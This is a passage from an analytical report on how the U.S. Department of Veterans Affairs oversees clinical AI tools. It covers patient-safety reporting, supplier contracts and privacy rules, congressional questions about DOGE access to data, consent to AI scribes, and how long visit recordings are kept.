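Worthington had told Budzinski that he expected the health system's ordinary monitoring to catch AI errors. The strongest evidence against this is that the health system's main reporting system had no reliable way to identify them. The center had asked in 2025 to add AI to the reporting system's list of causes, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had not made a formal decision.

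The OIG used Copilot Chat in its own review to go through interview transcripts and other evidence, a practice Graham (2026) reported on in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*. The inspectors said this use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. A doctor who corrects and signs a draft note could make the same argument. But the inspectors also used standardized prompts that colleagues had reviewed, and they checked the output against the original material. They had found no comparable system for clinicians' prompts.

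### The VA's response

After the January memorandum, the VA's AI leaders gave the patient safety center a place on the committee that assesses AI in VHA, and the center planned to add an AI category to the reporting system and teach staff to recognize AI-related incidents.

In May 2026, John Bartrum, the under secretary for health, responded to the OIG's three recommendations. He agreed in principle to define which clinical uses of chat tools are allowed and who oversees them. He fully agreed to consider applying the scribe's safeguards to chat tools and to include AI risks in existing patient safety programs. He set April 2027 as the target for all three, a year after the federal deadline for documenting safeguards on high-impact AI.

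The OIG had told Bartrum only to evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to chat tools. He went further and said VHA would write guidance to ensure that the tools are tested before deployment and monitored afterward when clinicians use them in care, with penalties for inappropriate use. NAII and the chief AI officer's team, which had introduced the chat tools without the patient safety center, lead the group that will write the guidance.

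The VA plans to release new tools before the rules on clinical use are due in spring 2027. McManus announced on September 2, 2026, that the department would introduce general-use AI that would "fundamentally change how we work", along with more training, according to MeriTalk. The patient safety center has supplied safety information for upcoming releases.

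## Whether existing privacy rules are enough

The VA is still writing its rules for clinical use of chat tools, but Worthington thought it already had the security and privacy rules it needed for AI. In September 2025, Tom Barrett asked him how the VA makes sure that companies don't use veterans' data for other purposes. According to the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs transcript, Worthington replied that "there is not a second set of rules for AI systems". He said that the VA had strict rules for all technology, and that an AI system had to meet them before it could handle veterans' data.

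He had taken the same view at a hearing on January 29, 2024, where he already introduced himself as chief AI officer. The House Committee on Veterans' Affairs published the transcript as *The Future of Data Privacy and Artificial Intelligence at VA* (2025). When asked how the VA would balance new technology with privacy, Worthington said "that problem is not new". He expected to apply most of the department's policies the same way whether or not a system used AI.

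Worthington's 2025 claim was wrong if taken literally, because the White House memorandum M-25-21 sets extra requirements for high-impact AI. He described some of them later in the same hearing. He probably meant that AI gets no exemption from the ordinary rules. That is reassuring if those rules work and cover the problems AI raises, but legislators from both parties had doubts about this.

### The protections he named

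The main protection is the authority to operate, the formal approval a federal system needs before it handles real data. In his written statement for the January 2024 hearing, Worthington said that independent assessors test a supplier's hardware and software, and an official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, without giving the supplier a say.

Cloud services also go through FedRAMP, a government-wide security program. Worthington told a February 2024 hearing that many health care suppliers were unfamiliar with it. Charles Rockefeller, co-founder of the health software company CuraPatient, told the same hearing that his company had spent over two years on certification and put 421 security controls in place. Certification is demanding, but it shows only that a system is secure enough to hold the data. The VA had approved VA GPT for use with its data, but the VA Office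 of Inspector General still found staff sharing untested prompts for clinical notes.

Worthington also told Congress that the VA reviews each use of AI and writes an impact assessment for it. Matt Rosendale, the Montana Republican who chaired the technology subcommittee, had asked in January 2024 whether anyone had ever rejected a proposed use. Worthington said he would have to check. In February, Rosendale asked whether any veterans had refused AI, and Worthington knew of no specific examples. The reviews may well have improved the approved projects, but a single rejection would have been better evidence that the reviews matter.

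The VA's contracts are meant to stop suppliers from using its data for themselves. Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican and a doctor, cited a news report that photographs from patients' medical records had ended up in a public AI training data set without the patients' permission. Worthington said the contracts were explicit about what suppliers could do with VA data, and that the department would try to keep the data out of "some general purpose model". In February 2024 he added that AI was making the data more valuable, so the VA wanted to check whether its contracts were clear enough.

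By September 2025 Worthington was describing two arrangements with suppliers. When a supplier helps train a model, the contract lets it use health information for only one purpose, and the work is often done on systems the VA runs. When staff use a large language model, a big cloud company typically provides it in an environment reserved for the VA and attests that it meets the department's security requirements.

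Barrett had asked how the VA knows that companies follow the rule. Worthington described what the companies promise and what the VA checks before launch, but he did not describe any later inspection of what a company had done with the data.

The purpose written into a contract can also be broad or narrow. The Orlando VA Health Care System told patients that it uses information from the scribe "solely for the purpose of supporting clinical documentation". Chuck Ritter of Abridge, who has larger plans, told Becker’s Hospital Review that a recorded conversation "becomes computable", and the article described tools that would bring up a veteran's history before a visit and follow up on referrals afterward. These tools could help the same patient, but they go beyond writing a note.

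In January 2024, Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked Worthington what would happen to someone who released veterans' data. Worthington passed the question to John Oswalt, the VA's chief privacy officer. Oswalt said he had seen the government cancel contracts, and that the VA would probably refer egregious cases to its inspector general. Self wanted severe penalties written into the contracts from the start.

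Self then raised a case involving Lighthouse, a VA program that gives outside software developers access to the department's data. He said companies had made money from veterans' personal information. Worthington wasn't sure the VA had called this a breach, but said its lawyers had found some partners out of compliance with the law and the department had removed them. Self thought removal was too weak a penalty because a company could profit from the data and lose only its access. He was right about the incentive, and removing a company also doesn't recover data it has already shared.

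### Contractors, breaches and privacy staff

Rosendale doubted that the VA could control its suppliers. He said that thousands of contractors and partner companies already had access to veterans' data, that AI was appearing in all sorts of software, and that "controlling how they apply AI will be extremely difficult." Worthington partly agreed about the trend, saying in February 2024 that suppliers were gradually adding AI features to existing products. The VA might therefore approve a product without AI and later find that an update had added it. The ordinary rules can deal with this only if the supplier tells the VA about the change and someone at the department reviews it.

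Rosendale also said the VA had a data breach every few months. In Clarksburg, West Virginia, a medical center sent 700 letters with veterans' Social Security numbers printed where the ZIP codes should have been. In Asheville, North Carolina, three people received files containing information on about 1,500 veterans. Oswalt could not say how long the VA had taken to respond to either incident. Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick counted at least seven breaches in almost two years, affecting over 4,000 veterans. Miller-Meeks described one in late 2023 that affected nearly 50,000, and nobody at the hearing explained why the figures differed.

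The Clarksburg and Asheville cases were mailing and messaging mistakes with no sign of AI involvement. They still weaken Worthington's argument, because he relied on rules that had not prevented them.

In September 2025, Nikki Budzinski said she was "not convinced that VA is prepared to deploy this technology just yet". She cited further security incidents, many of them at contractors, and a plan to cut at least 20% of the VA's technology staff. Carol Harris of the Government Accountability Office said the VA had reported needing more privacy officers to handle the extra demands on data security. Harris wanted the department to fill more of those positions because so many of its AI uses were high-impact.

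Harris also reported that VA officials saw existing federal policy, including the rules on privacy and cybersecurity, as a possible obstacle to adopting generative AI. So the rules do restrain the department. A shortage of privacy officers could slow the department in applying them and lead to more mistakes.

### The questions about DOGE

Budzinski was also worried about people inside the VA. She named six employees and asked Worthington about their access to veterans' data and their links to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. He said he had "come across several of them" and was "not exactly clear on the relationship" with DOGE, but believed they were VA employees who at points "were introduced as also being part of the DOGE movement".

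Worthington said "I am not aware" when asked whether any of them had accessed medical records or other data that identified veterans. When asked whether they had ever asked him, or anyone he knew, to duplicate data sets, he said, "No, I was not." Budzinski then asked him to commit that no veteran's data had left the department. He answered that "as far as I understand" all VA employees followed its security procedures, which "always is a key priority".

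These answers leave open whether the six employees saw patient records. Worthington spoke only for himself about copying data, and on the last question he said what he believed the procedure was but did not make the commitment she wanted. Mark Takano, the senior Democrat on the full committee, had written to Veterans Affairs Secretary Doug Collins about DOGE that June. Takano (2025) complained that Collins had refused to say directly at a Senate hearing whether DOGE staff had accessed patients' medical records. Budzinski said in September that the VA had still not replied.

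Supplier contracts do not protect data from an employee who already has access. The VA has to decide which employees need the data and check what they do with it. Congress needed the answers Takano was asking for to judge whether the VA had done so.

### What veterans are told

Even if the VA controlled access perfectly, it could still use AI on veterans' records without telling them. When Rosendale asked about this in January 2024, Stephania Griffin, who ran VHA's privacy office, confirmed that the VA gave patients no specific notice when AI analyzed their information. She said federal privacy law is "technology neutral", so the VA must tell patients how it uses and shares their data, but not what technology it uses. Gil Alterovitz said his institute was piloting "model cards", which briefly explain an AI tool to patients or doctors, but he agreed that the VA had no consistent way of informing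 veterans.

Worthington's argument is weakest on privacy. Because AI fell under the same privacy rules as everything else, veterans got no specific notice of its use.

Rosendale asked him in February when that would change. Worthington said the VA was working with its ethicists and had no date. He expected to base disclosure on the public inventory of AI uses, which he admitted was "a pretty technical document" that the department would have to make understandable. Rosendale accused the VA of "putting the cart before the horse" by using AI before it had a way to get consent, and called this dangerous and dishonest. Worthington replied that much of the AI in use came with approved medical devices, and that the ethicists would have to work out where existing guidance was enough and where the VA needed new requirements. That position was more careful than his position in 2025. Asking for separate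 consent every time software helps a radiologist read a scan would be excessive, but less so for a tool that records a private conversation.

In September 2025, Budzinski asked how veterans would learn about AI in benefits decisions or medical assessments, where there may be no clinician present to explain it. Worthington again pointed to the VA's published AI inventory and strategy. When she asked whether the department could do more to draw veterans' attention to them, he said it was always listening to veterans' feedback.

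The VA's AI inventory has improved. In January 2024, Self complained that the VA had given the House a list of 128 uses and the Senate a list of 300, and Worthington called the inventory "a work in progress". The current inventory has 367 entries, 215 of them high-impact, according to Military Times' *VA uses hundreds of AI systems* (2026). Jon Retzer of Disabled American Veterans, an advocacy group, told Military Times that the inventory was an important step but gave little insight into how the VA monitors the tools or what happens when they go wrong.

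A veteran also can't use it to find out whether the VA used a particular tool on his own scan or claim. At the September hearing, Mohammad Ghassemi, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, suggested something that would come closer to this. Like a nutrition label, it would show patients which parts of their care came from an AI model and which from a clinician's judgment.

### Consent to the scribe

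A clinician using an AI scribe is in the room with the patient and can ask for consent. In Minneapolis, clinicians ask permission at each visit before turning the scribe on, and refusing does not affect a patient's care, according to Bayer in *Minneapolis VA Healthcare System introduces new AI technology*. The VA Southern Nevada Healthcare System also says it records with "the Veteran's verbal consent".

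Elsewhere the department's wording is closer to an opt-out. On a page for patients, the VA writes, "You may opt out at any time". Quinn Slaven, the VA's press secretary, told Military Times that providers ask first and explain how the scribe works. He also said they will use it if the veteran "chooses not to opt out". The difference matters when a patient is unsure and says nothing, because the scribe should stay off under the opt-in that Budzinski described to Congress.

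Markus Williams, a Navy veteran, told Military Times that he refused the AI scribe because he didn't really know how the VA was using the AI, and that the nurse who asked "didn't seem too happy". Tim King, an Army veteran, had received an email about the scribe but said nobody had asked him, possibly because his clinicians don't use one. These are only two people, but Williams's account suggests that patients may not learn much from a quick question at the start of a visit.

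James McLain of the Milwaukee VA thought consent would come easily because the VA had long encouraged veterans to record their own visits. The scribe "just seems like the next step", he told Becker's. But with a scribe, the VA decides how long to keep the recording, a choice veterans make themselves when they record visits on their own phones.

### How long the VA keeps recordings

Worthington offered to send Barrett details on whether the VA deletes recordings after transcription, saying "we have got that accounted for". The published hearing record does not include those details, though the VA may have sent them to the committee privately.

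VA officials have since answered Barrett's question publicly, and the department does not delete the audio right away. They told ABC15 that it typically keeps audio for no more than 30 days, in case of follow-up requests, and then deletes it permanently. Bayer also told Minneapolis patients that deletion is automatic after 30 days. The Orlando and Southern Nevada announcements promised to protect patients' privacy but did not mention how long the VA keeps the audio.

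A shorter period seems possible. The Defense Health Agency's *AI Scribe technology for medical professionals reduces notetaking* (2026) describes a clinician in the military's health system who tells her patients that she will edit the note at the end of the visit and "the recording will be deleted". At the VA, Abridge alone recorded more than 65,000 visits a month on average in the first half of 2026. If the VA keeps each recording for the full 30 days, it stores tens of thousands of private conversations at any time.

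As far as officials have explained it, the 30-day limit also applies only to audio. Abridge's system produces a full transcript too, which can reveal almost as much as the recording. Reba Schenk, an Abridge vice president, told ABC15 that once the company has supported the clinician's work "the data goes away", but she did not say when, or whether "the data" includes the transcript.

Deleting everything immediately would also have a drawback, because veterans can ask the VA to correct their medical records and the recording is the best evidence of what they said. A veteran who first reads his note two months after the visit and finds a mistake will probably be too late to use the recording.
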